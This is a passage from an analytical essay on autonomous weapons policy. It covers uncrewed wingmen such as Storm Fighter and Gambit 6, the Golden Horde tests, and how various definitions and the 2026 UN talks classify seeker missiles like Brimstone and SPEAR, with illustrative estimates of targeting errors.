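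That successor is Storm Fighter, a wingman project with £300 million in funding. BAE Systems has built a demonstrator called Brontanax, which the RAF plans to fly in 2027, Janes reported from Farnborough. Defence Secretary Wes Streeting wants Storm Fighter operational by the end of the decade. He said in a July 2026 speech at the Farnborough air show that the aircraft would fly "five at a time and 500 miles ahead of the Typhoon pilots controlling them".

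That distance would make it hard for a person to stay in contact with the wingman. Radio waves travel roughly in straight lines, so the Earth's curve limits the range of a direct link. Two aircraft at heights h₁ and h₂, in metres, can reach each other over about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. If both fly at 12,000 m, the range is about 900 km, which is enough to cover 500 miles (805 km). If the wingman then descends below about 7,400 m at that distance while the other aircraft stays at 12,000 m, it loses the direct link and needs a satellite or another aircraft to relay the signal. An enemy could jam those links as well.

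### Golden Horde

The US Air Force Research Laboratory tested cooperating munitions in a programme called Golden Horde, which began in 2019. It added a radio, a processor and a seeker that homes in on GPS jammers to the Small Diameter Bomb, a glide bomb that normally flies to fixed coordinates. The radios let the bombs share data and divide up targets in flight.

The bombs used "play calling", a term from American football. Planners loaded each bomb with a playbook of group behaviours, and certain conditions switched each play on or off. A hypothetical play might send one bomb after a jammer if at least three bombs were still flying, while the others continued to their original targets. Planners also loaded rules of engagement, which specified what the bombs should do if they found no acceptable target.

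AFRL ran three flight tests:

1. In December 2020, two bombs chose their highest-priority targets, but a faulty software load kept the new locations from reaching their navigation systems. They flew to a fallback point that planners had set in advance.
2. In February 2021, four bombs found a target that appeared during the test, assigned themselves to several targets and timed their strikes to coincide, according to AFRL. The software fault did not recur.
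3. In May 2021, six bombs from two F-16 fighters linked up with one another and with a ground station, which sent them a new high-priority target. Two bombs then struck one location at the same time and two others struck separate targets, as AFRL (2021) reported. The announcement doesn't mention what the remaining two hit.

These tests showed that a small group of bombs could share information and adjust its plan. But there were only three flights, all on a test range, so we can learn little from them about how often the bombs would divide their targets badly, or how they would perform if an enemy jammed their radios.

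The programme ended without producing a weapon. AFRL had planned a cooperating version of an air-launched decoy and a joint test with the bombs, originally for 2022, but dropped both. General Arnold Bunch, who led the command that buys Air Force equipment, said the technology would not yet move into a funded acquisition programme, according to Defense News' *US Air Force completes tests of swarming munitions* (2021). He called live testing costly and labour-intensive. The Air Force turned to a simulation environment called the Colosseum, where engineers could test software before flying it.

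AFRL's fact sheet, *Golden Horde Colosseum*, calls the weapons semi-autonomous because they would attack only "targets or specific target groups" that a person had selected before the mission. A target group leaves more of the choice to the bombs than a single nominated target. The target that appeared in the second test was presumably in a group that people had approved, although AFRL doesn't say so. Orchestrike is stricter because its target list is fixed.

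AFRL also said the same technology could go into drones, ground vehicles and underwater vehicles. If an air force copied a bomb's playbook into a wingman, the two would divide targets the same way. They would differ in how long they could search, how many weapons they carried and whether they came back.

### When one uncrewed machine launches another

On 21 July 2026 General Atomics and MBDA signed a memorandum on fitting SPEAR to the remotely piloted MQ-9B and to Gambit 6, a wingman for attacking air defences and other ground targets. According to General Atomics' *New GA-ASI Gambit 6 UCAV Adds Air-To-Ground Operations for International CCA* (2025), Gambit 6 airframes will be available to foreign buyers from 2027 and European versions from 2029.

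The memorandum commits the companies to the integration work, and no uncrewed aircraft has yet fired a SPEAR. D'Urso (2026) noted in *GA-ASI and MBDA Partner to Integrate SPEAR on MQ-9B and Gambit 6* that the pictures released with the memorandum are concept art. In General Atomics' *GA-ASI and MBDA Commit To Weapons Collaboration* (2026), the companies say that both aircraft will be able to "carry and use" the missile, but they don't say who would choose its targets.

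With a wingman and a missile like SPEAR, target selection can happen twice. Somebody or something decides to release the missile towards a vehicle or an area, and then the seeker settles on an object when it arrives. The possible combinations leave very different amounts to people:

| Decision at release | What the missile does | Who or what chose the object hit |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves one nominated vehicle | Finds that vehicle | The person |
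| A person approves a search area | Picks a valid target there | The missile |
| The wingman's software nominates a vehicle and fires | Finds that vehicle | The wingman |
| The wingman's software picks a search area and fires | Picks a valid target there | The missile, in an area that no person approved |

The US Air Force's promise that its wingmen "will not autonomously employ weapons" rules out the last two rows and allows the first two. It requires a person to approve every shot but not to choose every target. A wingman could therefore launch a missile that chose which vehicle to hit, as the Brimstones did near Sebha. The person who approved the shot would not know which vehicle the missile would hit.

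On the RAF's Protector, a version of the MQ-9B, remote pilots decide when to fire, so only its Brimstone 3 missiles could choose a target automatically. Engineers finished qualifying the missile for Protector on 18 June 2026, according to General Atomics' *GA-ASI Completes Qualification Testing for UK Protector Weapons* (2026).

Two automatic choices may be safer or more dangerous than one. Suppose a wingman's software nominates a bus by mistake in 5 attacks out of 100. If the missile only looks for the nominated object, it will hit the bus in nearly all of those attacks. If it also compares the object with stored signatures of military vehicles and rejects nine buses out of ten, it will hit a bus in about one attack in 200. That lower figure holds only if the missile doesn't tend to repeat the aircraft's mistakes. If both use similar radars, a bus that fooled the aircraft is more likely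 than most to fool the missile too.

The Royal Navy also launched a missile from an uncrewed boat, MADFOX, during a NATO exercise off Portugal in September 2021. An American Puma drone found a target, an uncrewed Spanish boat playing the enemy, and sent its data to a control centre on land, which passed them to MADFOX before the launch (Royal Navy, 2021).

In a US/UK demonstration, a Switchblade 300 fired from an uncrewed surface vessel flew to the coordinates it had received, and the operators called it off before impact. Scott (2021), in *Switchblade 300 fired from USV as part of US/UK sensor-to-shooter demo*, calls it a precision-guided missile. Popular Science's *Watch a team of robots launch and target a missile* calls it a loitering missile and places it closer to a missile than an aircraft because of its short flight time.

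Popular Science describes a sequence that machines carried out after people started it. People seem to have had more control in the Royal Navy's account, because the data passed through a control centre, though neither account identifies who gave the order to fire. The boat that fired the missile had no crew, but the Switchblade flew to coordinates and did not have to pick a boat, so the test did not include two automatic choices of target. Unlike a crew that fired an original Brimstone, the operators could stop the attack after launch.

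### What depends on the label

Whether a machine is called a munition or an aircraft can change when a person has to approve an attack. A person approves a munition at launch, and anything it does afterwards counts as part of its flight. An armed aircraft needs a further approval each time it releases a weapon, at least under the current American rule. An expendable remote carrier with a built-in warhead might fly for an hour before it attacks. If the air force calls it a munition, the last approval may come at launch, an hour before the strike, but if the air force calls it a wingman and applies the spirit of its rule, a person has to approve the final dive.

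Whether a weapon is called a munition or an aircraft matters less under British policy, because the policy requires appropriate human involvement for both. But officials still have to decide what involvement is appropriate, and a commander could argue that what was appropriate for Brimstone is also appropriate for an expendable drone.

Safety rules differ too. In Britain the Military Aviation Authority regulates military flying, and a separate regulator deals with munitions and explosives. An aircraft that flies over people for years needs evidence that it will stay in the air, while checks on a missile that flies once focus on safe storage, carriage and release. The RAF already expects to relax some of its normal processes for uncrewed aircraft. Under its strategy, a low level of certification might mean that crews do all their training in simulators. For high-risk operations the RAF may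 "modify, adjust, or dispense with" some of the regulation that normally applies to buying equipment, but this doesn't loosen the law of war or the rules of engagement.

Legal reviews apply under either label. States that have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful. Reviewers would examine how a new missile's seeker chooses a target, but they might treat a new aircraft that carries already approved missiles as a mere carrier and examine its targeting software less closely.

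The INF Treaty, in force between the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) from 1988 to 2019, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. It defined a cruise missile as an uncrewed, self-propelled vehicle that uses aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. Russia claimed that this definition covered American armed drones. The United States answered that the treaty didn't restrict aircraft that return and fly again. That defence would have been weaker for an expendable remote carrier launched from the ground. The Missile Technology Control Regime, under which 35 countries coordinate their export controls, avoids the problem by classing cruise missiles as uncrewed aerial vehicles and applying range and payload limits to both.

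An air force that calls a remote carrier a munition could get it into service faster and need fewer approvals during an attack. A missile maker such as MBDA could sell it as a successor to weapons that governments have already accepted. The label would also help people who argue from precedent, because Brimstone's history would then count as the carrier's own. People on the ground would face more risk, because the last human check would come earlier and cover a longer search.

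Governments sometimes prefer to call uncrewed wingmen aircraft. The UK government's *The Defence Investment Plan* calls them "autonomous fighter jets", which sounds more impressive than a new kind of missile and makes the spending easier to present as renewal of the RAF. The label also makes voters and members of Parliament more likely to ask who decides when the jets fire.

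## How definitions of autonomous weapons treat seeker missiles

Definitions of an autonomous weapon mostly depend on what the weapon does after a person activates it, not on the label a government gives it, although that label can affect safety rules and approval procedures. *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (News, 2026) points out that an autonomous weapon need not look like a robot or use artificial intelligence. A missile that entered service in 2005 can therefore meet a definition written with future robots in mind.

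Three good test cases are Brimstone in its autonomous mode, Brimstone in its laser-guided dual mode, and SPEAR when a crew has nominated one target for it.

Most of the disagreement comes from the word "select". A Brimstone crew selects a kind of object and an area, and the missile selects the particular object within that area. So the crew selected the target if "target" means a column of tanks, but the missile selected it if "target" means one tank in the column.

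### Sharkey, Human Rights Watch and Heyns

Noel Sharkey, a British robotics professor who campaigns against such weapons, offered an early definition in 2012. As Marsh summarises it, a lethal fully autonomous robot operates in an open and unstructured environment and processes sensor information to move, select targets and fire, all without human supervision. Brimstone's autonomous mode meets nearly every part of this definition. It operates over ground that nobody has cleared or arranged, its processor steers the missile and picks the vehicle to hit, and the original version has no data link through which anyone could supervise it. Only "fire" fits loosely, because the missile is itself the weapon and does not launch another.

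Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) described a robot "capable of selecting targets and delivering force without any human input or interaction". Read literally, this excludes Brimstone, because the crew supplies coordinates and distances before launch. But it would also exclude an armed robot that someone had assigned an area to patrol, which Human Rights Watch can hardly have intended. If only input after launch counts, the definition covers Brimstone. The wording is clearer in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), which Human Rights Watch issued with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots. It describes weapons that select and engage targets "based on sensor processing rather than human input". This covers Brimstone in autonomous mode, when sensor processing determines which vehicle the missile hits.

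In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, defined autonomous robots as those that, once activated, can select and engage targets without *further* human intervention. The word "further" avoids the problem because the definition doesn't depend on what the crew loads before launch. Heyns thought the important element was the robot's autonomous "choice" of target, which describes the autonomous mode well.

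Dual mode falls outside all of these definitions because a person picks the vehicle and marks it. SPEAR with a nominated target is less clear. If it worked like the list-matching method that QinetiQ tested, its software would compare several objects and settle on one, which resembles selecting, but it would only be estimating which object a person had already chosen. An error would mean missing the nominated target and might cause a terrible accident, but a person would still have chosen the target. Heyns's definition and the others therefore probably exclude it.

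### What the RAF and the Ministry of Defence called Brimstone

Marsh found that a 2007 RAF guide to aircraft and weapons described Brimstone as "a fully autonomous, fire-and-forget, anti-armour weapon". In 2007, five years before *Losing Humanity*, "fully autonomous" was a selling point. The phrase probably meant little more than that the missile needed no help after launch, so it would be unfair to read it as a legal admission. But it does show that the RAF saw nothing odd in the description.

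In 2011 the Ministry of Defence published doctrine on uncrewed aircraft that set a far more demanding definition. An autonomous system had to understand "higher level intent and direction", perceive its surroundings, and act to bring about a desired state. Such systems would "in effect, be self-aware", with the same situational understanding as a human. Brimstone, which compares radar echoes with stored signatures, does not come close to meeting this definition, and neither did any other weapon of the time. Sharkey objected that nobody had such technology or was likely to have it soon. A machine with far less understanding could move, find targets and fire on its own without the ministry having to call it autonomous.

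The same doctrine nonetheless said that Brimstone "probably" achieves a degree of autonomous operation in certain environments. The two statements are compatible, since a weapon can operate autonomously for a few seconds in one setting without being an "autonomous system" in the doctrine's sense. But the ministry had noticed that the missile could operate in a way its own definition did not cover.

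Since 2022, British policy has instead relied on appropriate human involvement. A House of Lords committee urged the government in 2023 to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. Britain therefore has no current national definition that could include or exclude Brimstone. The policy applies to all three test cases, and in each the ministry has to decide whether the crew was sufficiently involved. For the autonomous mode, it would presumably point to the crew's choice of place, time and weapon.

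Britain has accepted a lower threshold in international talks. In September 2026 its delegate "warmly" welcomed a UN text that defines lethal autonomous weapons by function, according to the United Nations' transcript of a preparatory meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The drafts do not require a weapon to be self-aware.

### The American directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system much as Heyns does: once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It differs from Heyns in its semi-autonomous category, which covers weapons meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected.

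Fire-and-forget and lock-on-after-launch missiles belong in this second category only if the crew uses tactics that maximise the probability that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its view are ones the operator selected. The 2023 revision kept this condition.

Under the American definition, the same missile in the same mode can be semi-autonomous or autonomous, depending on whether the crew fires it at a specific target or target group. If an American crew had fired the salvo near Sebha, the Pentagon would probably have called the missiles semi-autonomous, even though no person chose any single vehicle. NATO had already located a concentration of armoured vehicles, the crews fired at that concentration, and a group of vehicles can be a specific target group. The same missiles would look autonomous if a crew fired them down a road only because it suspected that armour might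 be using it.

A larger search area is more likely to contain armoured vehicles the crew doesn't know about. Suppose such vehicles are scattered at random, with an invented average of one per 10 square kilometres. One Brimstone searching a strip 2 km long and 300 m wide covers 0.6 square kilometres, and the chance that the strip contains no unknown vehicle is e^(−0.06), or 94%. Twelve missiles searching strips of that size side by side cover 7.2 square kilometres, and the chance falls to e^(−0.72), or 49%. The directive sets no minimum probability. "Maximise" could mean that the crew did the best it could, in which case even 49% might qualify.

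The condition also fits Brimstone imperfectly. It refers to what is in view when the seeker activates, which suits a missile that locks on at once. Brimstone's beam keeps moving over new ground for several seconds after activation, so a vehicle outside the first view can still become the target.

The category matters because the Pentagon normally requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, while a semi-autonomous one goes through the ordinary process. Under the 2012 text, if communications fail, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform may not select and engage a target unless an authorised operator had already selected that target or the specific target group it belongs to.

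A presidential memorandum in June 2026 told the Pentagon to update its policy by early September, so a newer text may replace the definitions described here.

### The Red Cross draws the line at a target profile

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has the definition that fits seeker missiles most closely. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025 and later updated, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After a person activates the weapon, sensor information triggers the attack based on a generalised target profile. The ICRC's examples of such profiles include the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, which comes very close to describing Brimstone's autonomous mode.

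The ICRC's examples of autonomous weapons include mines, sensor-fused munitions (the CBU-97 is one), certain loitering munitions, and the guns and launchers that automatically shoot down missiles approaching a ship or tank. The ICRC doesn't name Brimstone. However, it includes weapons that are autonomous only in some modes, so Brimstone could count in autonomous mode but not in dual mode.

Under the ICRC's definition, autonomous navigation or "locking on" to pre-defined targets does not make a weapon autonomous, so SPEAR with a nominated target is not an autonomous weapon. But the same missile could be one under different instructions. A crew that sends SPEAR after a launcher that a radar aircraft saw ten minutes ago has pre-defined a target. If the crew instead tells it to attack any launcher of that type within 5 km, it has supplied a target profile, though the seeker might do almost the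 same processing in both cases.

The ICRC worries that the user can't determine in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. Brimstone raises this worry in a limited form. In the earlier example, the crew knew when any strike would happen to within about four seconds and where to within 2 km, but not which vehicle the missile would hit.

The original Brimstone also differs from most weapons that armed forces already use this way. The ICRC says that people supervise almost all of those weapons in real time and can intervene, and that most operate where there are no civilians. Tornado crews near Sebha couldn't supervise their missiles in real time and intervene, though there may have been no civilians around the vehicles.

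### The United Nations text

The most recent definition comes from talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts spent three years drafting elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the AFP report *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (Express Tribune, 2026), 128 countries support the text.

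The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. It does not exclude a system just because an operator sets the target parameters. This provision matters for Brimstone because its crew sets several of the parameters and its engineers set the rest.

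The word "identify" might have excluded Brimstone from the definition. In the NATO usage described earlier, Brimstone's seeker can probably recognise a tank but might not identify the model. A government that wanted the missile excluded could argue that it only recognises targets. This argument seems weak, because diplomats rarely use the word so strictly, but the group did spend time on these verbs. *Make It or Break It* (Varella, 2025) reported that delegates at the September 2025 session discussed wording from the ICRC on the "critical functions" of such weapons.

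By the last session, the draft definition excluded weapons that engage a specific target, or group of targets, that people have determined. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript with no official standing, records the delegates' debate over this exclusion. Germany's delegate referred to concerns that "the exclusion of systems like fire-and-forget" would make the definition too narrow, and thought an amendment from Brazil might address those concerns. Panama described the amendment as a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. Ireland's delegate supported it, arguing that an operator's earlier assessment of the target becomes less reliable the longer a system operates and the farther it travels.

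Much of the dispute concerned word order. The draft had "group of targets". The chair proposed "specific group of targets", while the ICRC, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh preferred "group of specific targets". If a drone photographs a platoon of four tanks, and a crew fires at the platoon with a missile that picks one of the four, the crew has determined a specific group. To determine a group of specific targets, somebody would have had to select each tank. Bangladesh's delegate wanted this stricter wording because it extends human control beyond the category of target to the individual objects.

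The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept his own word order but recorded how the group understood the wording. According to another automatic United Nations transcript, from 4 September, he explained that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a class of targets, and the system identifies and attacks the objects that belong to it, the system still falls within the definition.

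Because Brimstone searches an area, it would normally fall into the class case. The Sebha strike is harder to classify because NATO had identified a particular formation to attack, which on the chair's account points towards exclusion. But the crews gave the missiles only a class of object and an area to search, and the missiles could not distinguish the formation's vehicles from any other armour that drove into that area.

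In the same statement the chair said that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. Every Brimstone with an autonomous mode can pick a vehicle from a class. On a strict reading, the missile therefore counts as an autonomous weapon even when the crew uses the laser, and it counted as one at Sebha as well. The chair asked delegates to read the two sentences together and consistently, which makes a missile with several modes hard to classify. Turkey's delegate then put on record a national interpretation that references to human control don't require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

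### Results for the three cases

| Definition | Brimstone, autonomous mode | Brimstone, dual mode | SPEAR with a nominated target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey, 2012 | Inside | Outside, because a person selects the vehicle | Outside, because a person selected the target |
| Human Rights Watch, 2012 | Inside, if only input after launch counts | Outside | Outside |
| Heyns, 2013 | Inside | Outside | Outside, though the software does match objects |
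| UK doctrine, 2011 | Outside, because it lacks human-like understanding | Outside | Outside |
| UK policy since 2022 | No definition; appropriate human involvement required | Same | Same |
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | Semi-autonomous if tactics leave only selected targets in view, otherwise autonomous | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous |
| ICRC | Inside, because a target profile triggers the attack | Outside | Outside, because the target is pre-defined |
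| UN experts, 2026 | Inside, with some doubt if people identified the formation | Outside as used, but perhaps inside by capability | Outside, if the missile can only attack nominated targets |

Every definition that gives a fixed answer, except the British doctrine, classifies the missile in its autonomous mode as an autonomous weapon. Under Human Rights Watch's 2012 wording, the answer depends on how one reads "input". Under the American and UN definitions, it depends on the attack, because both allow the target to be a group of vehicles. The classification then depends on how much the crew knows about the group, which no inspector could determine by examining the missile.

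### Marsh's argument

Marsh, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, recognized in 2014 that Brimstone would be a problem for the year-old Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Earlier bans on landmines and cluster munitions succeeded, he argued, because campaigners showed that the weapons did unacceptable harm and persuaded governments that they could do without them. Hardly anyone doubts the harm nuclear weapons do to civilians, but the states that have them keep them because they think them necessary.

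He then applied the definitions of Sharkey, Human Rights Watch and Heyns literally and concluded that Brimstone counts as an autonomous weapon. Other missiles qualified too. MBDA advertised the seeker of one version of its Exocet anti-ship missile as able to "discriminate and select targets at sea", and the Norwegian company Kongsberg claimed that its Joint Strike Missile could recognise a ship's class. By their own definitions, campaigners who thought they were preventing a future weapon were asking armed forces to give up missiles they already had.

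They could avoid this by raising the threshold, but Marsh thought that would be worse. The British definition of 2011 excluded all current technology and probably everything engineers would build in the foreseeable future, so a state could support a ban written that way and still deploy any robot it wanted. He also noticed that such a ban would, paradoxically, cover the machines to which the campaign's main complaint applies least. The complaint is that machines can't make the ethical and contextual judgements people make, but a machine with human-like understanding presumably could.

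A low threshold creates a different problem. A government will find it hard to argue that a weapon nobody has built is militarily essential, but much easier to defend one it already owns. Campaigners would have to explain why Brimstone was not essential or negotiate an exemption, and Marsh thought that creating this loophole would be a difficult decision. He added that the campaign had concentrated on armed robots and drones, whereas existing autonomous weapons looked like ordinary missiles, which are harder to build a public movement against.

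His claim about the threshold has held up well. The ICRC's definition, written more than a decade later with close attention to existing weapons, leads to the same conclusion. He also predicted that deployed weapons would be hard to give up, and the arguments over fire-and-forget systems at the UN largely confirmed this.

He may have overestimated how hard Brimstone in particular would be to give up. A government can keep the missile and stop using its autonomous mode, as the RAF did in Afghanistan with little disadvantage. Autonomy would be harder to give up in anti-ship missiles, because many fly more than 100 km, the ships move during the flight, and there may be nobody close enough to hold a laser on one. Without the ability to find a ship, these missiles would lose most of their usefulness to a navy.

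Weapons already in service can still be banned, as most states agreed to do with landmines and cluster munitions. But the ICRC observes that some of the most effective bans came before armies had used the weapon widely, and it cites blinding lasers and the exploding bullets that states renounced in 1868. Seeker missiles have been in wide use for decades, so it is too late to ban them that early.

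### Why a state might exempt such missiles

An officer who orders artillery fire on a column doesn't decide which tank each shell will hit. Lawyers ask whether the column was a lawful target and whether expected harm to civilians was excessive, and nobody calls the shell autonomous. On this view, the Sebha crews did the same thing with better ammunition. The comparison holds when the crew has located the column and little else is nearby. It fails when the missile searches ground the crew knows little about, because a shell lands roughly where the gunner aimed, whereas a seeker can steer the missile to a vehicle a kilometre or more from the expected one.

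Each missile is also tightly limited: it searches for seconds, strikes once, and destroys itself if it finds no valid target. Its target is normally an armoured vehicle, which is a military object by nature. Even the ICRC accepts that this lowers the risk. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts tanks, which remain military objects throughout, with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike.

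Another reason is that outsiders could hardly check a promise never to use one of a missile's two modes, because the missile looks the same whichever mode the crew selects. States that already own such missiles might also refuse to join a treaty that covered them, and the treaty would then mainly bind states that don't own any.

Ireland's objection applies to most of this. The case for exemption depends on short flights and small search areas, but a clause that exempts "fire-and-forget missiles" by name sets neither limit. A loitering munition that searches for two hours is also fire-and-forget. New Zealand's delegate would have preferred no strict exclusion, but asked that any exclusion be narrow and not free a weapon from other safeguards.

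A definition of autonomous weapons can also include Brimstone without making it illegal. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. For other autonomous weapons, states were to restrict the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the number of attacks. The system must not be able to change its mission parameters significantly by itself, and it needs either a way to be shut down in time or a self-destruct mechanism. The original Brimstone could satisfy most of these requirements with the settings it has had since 2005. Its weakest point is that nobody can call it back, but the draft allows self-destruction as an alternative.

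The later drafts became looser in at least one respect. The December version would have restricted such weapons to military objects. By August the ICRC was objecting that a limit to military objectives by nature had been removed, and it asked for the limit to be restored. That limit would have let Brimstone keep attacking tanks in autonomous mode but stopped a future version from attacking pickups that way. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate said after the final week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs.

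### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's member states met in Geneva from 16 November until the early hours of 21 November to decide what to do with the experts' report. About 100 countries had wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to the Greek site InfoCom. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

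The states agreed to a two-year process. The group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not given a clear mandate to negotiate one. It noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

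The rules for missiles already in service have not changed yet. No state has to withdraw Brimstone, disable its autonomous mode or report how it uses the missile. The existing laws of war still apply to every shot.

Exemptions also remain unsettled. The definition in the December 2025 draft did not rule out the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", and in September Turkey's delegate still understood the definition to leave room for future understandings. States that own seeker missiles therefore have until late 2028 to seek a clearer exclusion, and states that share Ireland's concern have the same period to narrow the existing one. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that he saw no convincing case for any additional restrictions, and that each state should decide for itself what form human control takes.

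## Does accepting the missile settle the case for wingmen?

Until the Geneva talks produce new rules, a government that wants its wingmen to pick their own targets can cite the missiles it already owns as a precedent, and anyone who objects has to explain where the comparison fails.

### The case that it does

Suppose soldiers have found enemy tanks in a 2 km by 2 km square of open country, and a commander orders an attack on them. A Typhoon crew fires one Brimstone into the square in autonomous mode, and the missile hits whichever tank its seeker matches to its stored signatures. Now suppose the crew instead sends a wingman over the square with one missile and the same stored signatures. The wingman's radar matches a tank to those signatures, and its software fires the missile.

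In both attacks, a person chose the place, the time and the kind of object to hit, but not the individual vehicle. A processor picked the tank in the same way each time, by comparing radar echoes with stored patterns. The processor was in the missile's nose in one attack and on the aircraft in the other, but a driver crossing the square faced the same risk.

The wingman could even be safer. Nobody could call off the original Brimstone after launch, but a crew with a working data link can stop a wingman at any time until it fires. The wingman can also circle for a second look and return with its missile if it finds no tank.

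Supporters can also appeal to the law. In a 2018 talk at the Carnegie Council, Paul Scharre said that the laws of war do not specify that a human must make any targeting decision. They forbid deliberate attacks on civilians and civilian deaths out of proportion to the military purpose. The ICRC reads the law more strictly and holds that people must judge whether each attack is lawful, even if machines do some of the technical work. Under both readings, it doesn't matter whether the sensor is in a missile or an aircraft.

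American policy already allows something close to this. A person who approves a wingman's shot may be approving a missile that then chooses which vehicle to hit. Heather Roff, a researcher at Oxford, argued in a talk summarised in the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that autonomous weapons would probably emerge in much this way, with armed forces combining existing uncrewed platforms and munitions before they built a single new machine. A commander would choose the battlespace without knowing which targets the combination would destroy. If a state accepts that, letting the aircraft make the final selection instead of the missile looks like a small step.

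For two attacks matched this closely, the argument is hard to reject. But air forces are buying wingmen that can fly far, stay airborne much longer than a missile and carry several weapons, and the argument has to hold for those aircraft too.

### Area and time

A weapon that searches more ground examines more vehicles and has more chances to make a mistake. The expected number of false acceptances is roughly

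N = D × A × p

where D is the number of civilian vehicles per square kilometre, A is the area searched, and p is the chance that the software wrongly accepts a civilian vehicle it examines. Assume that D is 5 and p is 0.001. The missile searches the 4 km² square. The wingman flies at 200 metres per second for two hours and searches a strip 5 km wide, which comes to 1,440 km of track.

| | Missile | Wingman on patrol |
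|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 4 km² | 7,200 km² |
| Civilian vehicles examined | 20 | 36,000 |
| Expected false acceptances | 0.02 | 36 |

The inputs are guesses, but the wingman searches 1,800 times as much ground as the missile, so its figure is 1,800 times as high whatever D and p are, provided they are the same for both weapons.

The calculation leaves out several things, including how many missiles the aircraft carries. A wingman with two missiles can't make 36 wrong strikes. But at this rate it would wrongly accept a vehicle every 200 seconds on average, so unless it met real targets first, it would fire both missiles at civilian vehicles in about seven minutes.

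A real patrol would also cross the same ground many times. If the wingman stayed inside a 20 km by 20 km area, it would cover each spot 18 times in two hours and see about 2,000 different vehicles, assuming none entered or left. If the software makes the same mistake about the same vehicle on every pass, the expected number of vehicles it wrongly accepts is only 2. If each pass is an independent chance of error, the expected number of false acceptances is still 36. The actual number is probably between the two, because a vehicle's radar signature changes with the viewing angle.

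A second look would also help. If it caught 99 errors out of 100, the expected number of errors for the full patrol would fall from 36 to 0.36, which is still 18 times the missile's figure. Even that reduction assumes that errors in the two looks are independent, but a bus that resembles a troop carrier from one side may well resemble it from the other.

Supporters can answer that the number of errors depends on the area searched, not the type of machine. Missiles that each search 4 km² would also produce 36 expected errors over 7,200 km². This is true, but it would take 1,800 missiles, and somebody would have to choose a square for each one. No air force would fire expensive missiles into squares where it had no reason to expect a tank.

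Losing a missile with every launch has limited this kind of searching before. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk cruise missile that flew a search pattern over the horizon to look for Soviet ships, and withdrew it in the 1990s. People familiar with the Navy's thinking told Scharre that it was hard to say when anyone would use it. A ship carried only a few of these missiles and couldn't recover them, so a captain who didn't know where the enemy was had little reason to launch one. Scharre expects drones to change this, because a drone that finds nothing can return. The wingman's ability to return made it look safer in the matched example, but it also removes one reason crews search only where they expect to find something.

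In the same talk, Scharre compared a homing missile to a police dog sent after a particular suspect, and a weapon that searches widely to a stray dog that might attack anyone. Brimstone's autonomous mode falls between the two, because the crew confines the missile tightly but nobody has chosen a specific target.

The size of the search area matters less where there are few civilian objects. Suppose the wingman is looking for enemy aircraft, and there is one civilian aircraft per 1,000 km² of sky. Even if the wingman's radar covers a strip 50 km wide, or 72,000 km² in two hours, it would examine about 72 civilian aircraft and wrongly accept 0.07 of them on average. That is only three or four times the missile's figure, although a single mistake could kill everyone aboard an airliner. The first American wingman to fire a missile used an air-to-air weapon, so the precedent argument may work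 best for this kind of patrol.

The simplest reply to the area objection is to confine the wingman to a search area no larger than the missile's. Over 4 km², the expected number of false acceptances returns to 0.02, and a wingman searching a strip 5 km wide would cover that area in four seconds. The wingman also needs a time limit. If it circled over the square for two hours while 100 vehicles an hour drove through, it would examine about 220 vehicles, and the expected number of false acceptances would rise to 0.22, eleven times the missile's figure.

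### Several attacks from one decision

A Brimstone destroys itself in its only attack, whereas a wingman can strike several targets in one flight, then rearm and go out again.

Counting strikes does not help opponents much, though. A Tornado crew could set off twelve strikes with one decision, more than a wingman with two missiles could make in a sortie. States have also set a numerical limit in law for weapons of this type, and a wingman could easily stay below it. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions doesn't ban a munition with fewer than ten submunitions, provided each one is designed to detect and attack a single object and meets other conditions, such as being able to destroy itself.

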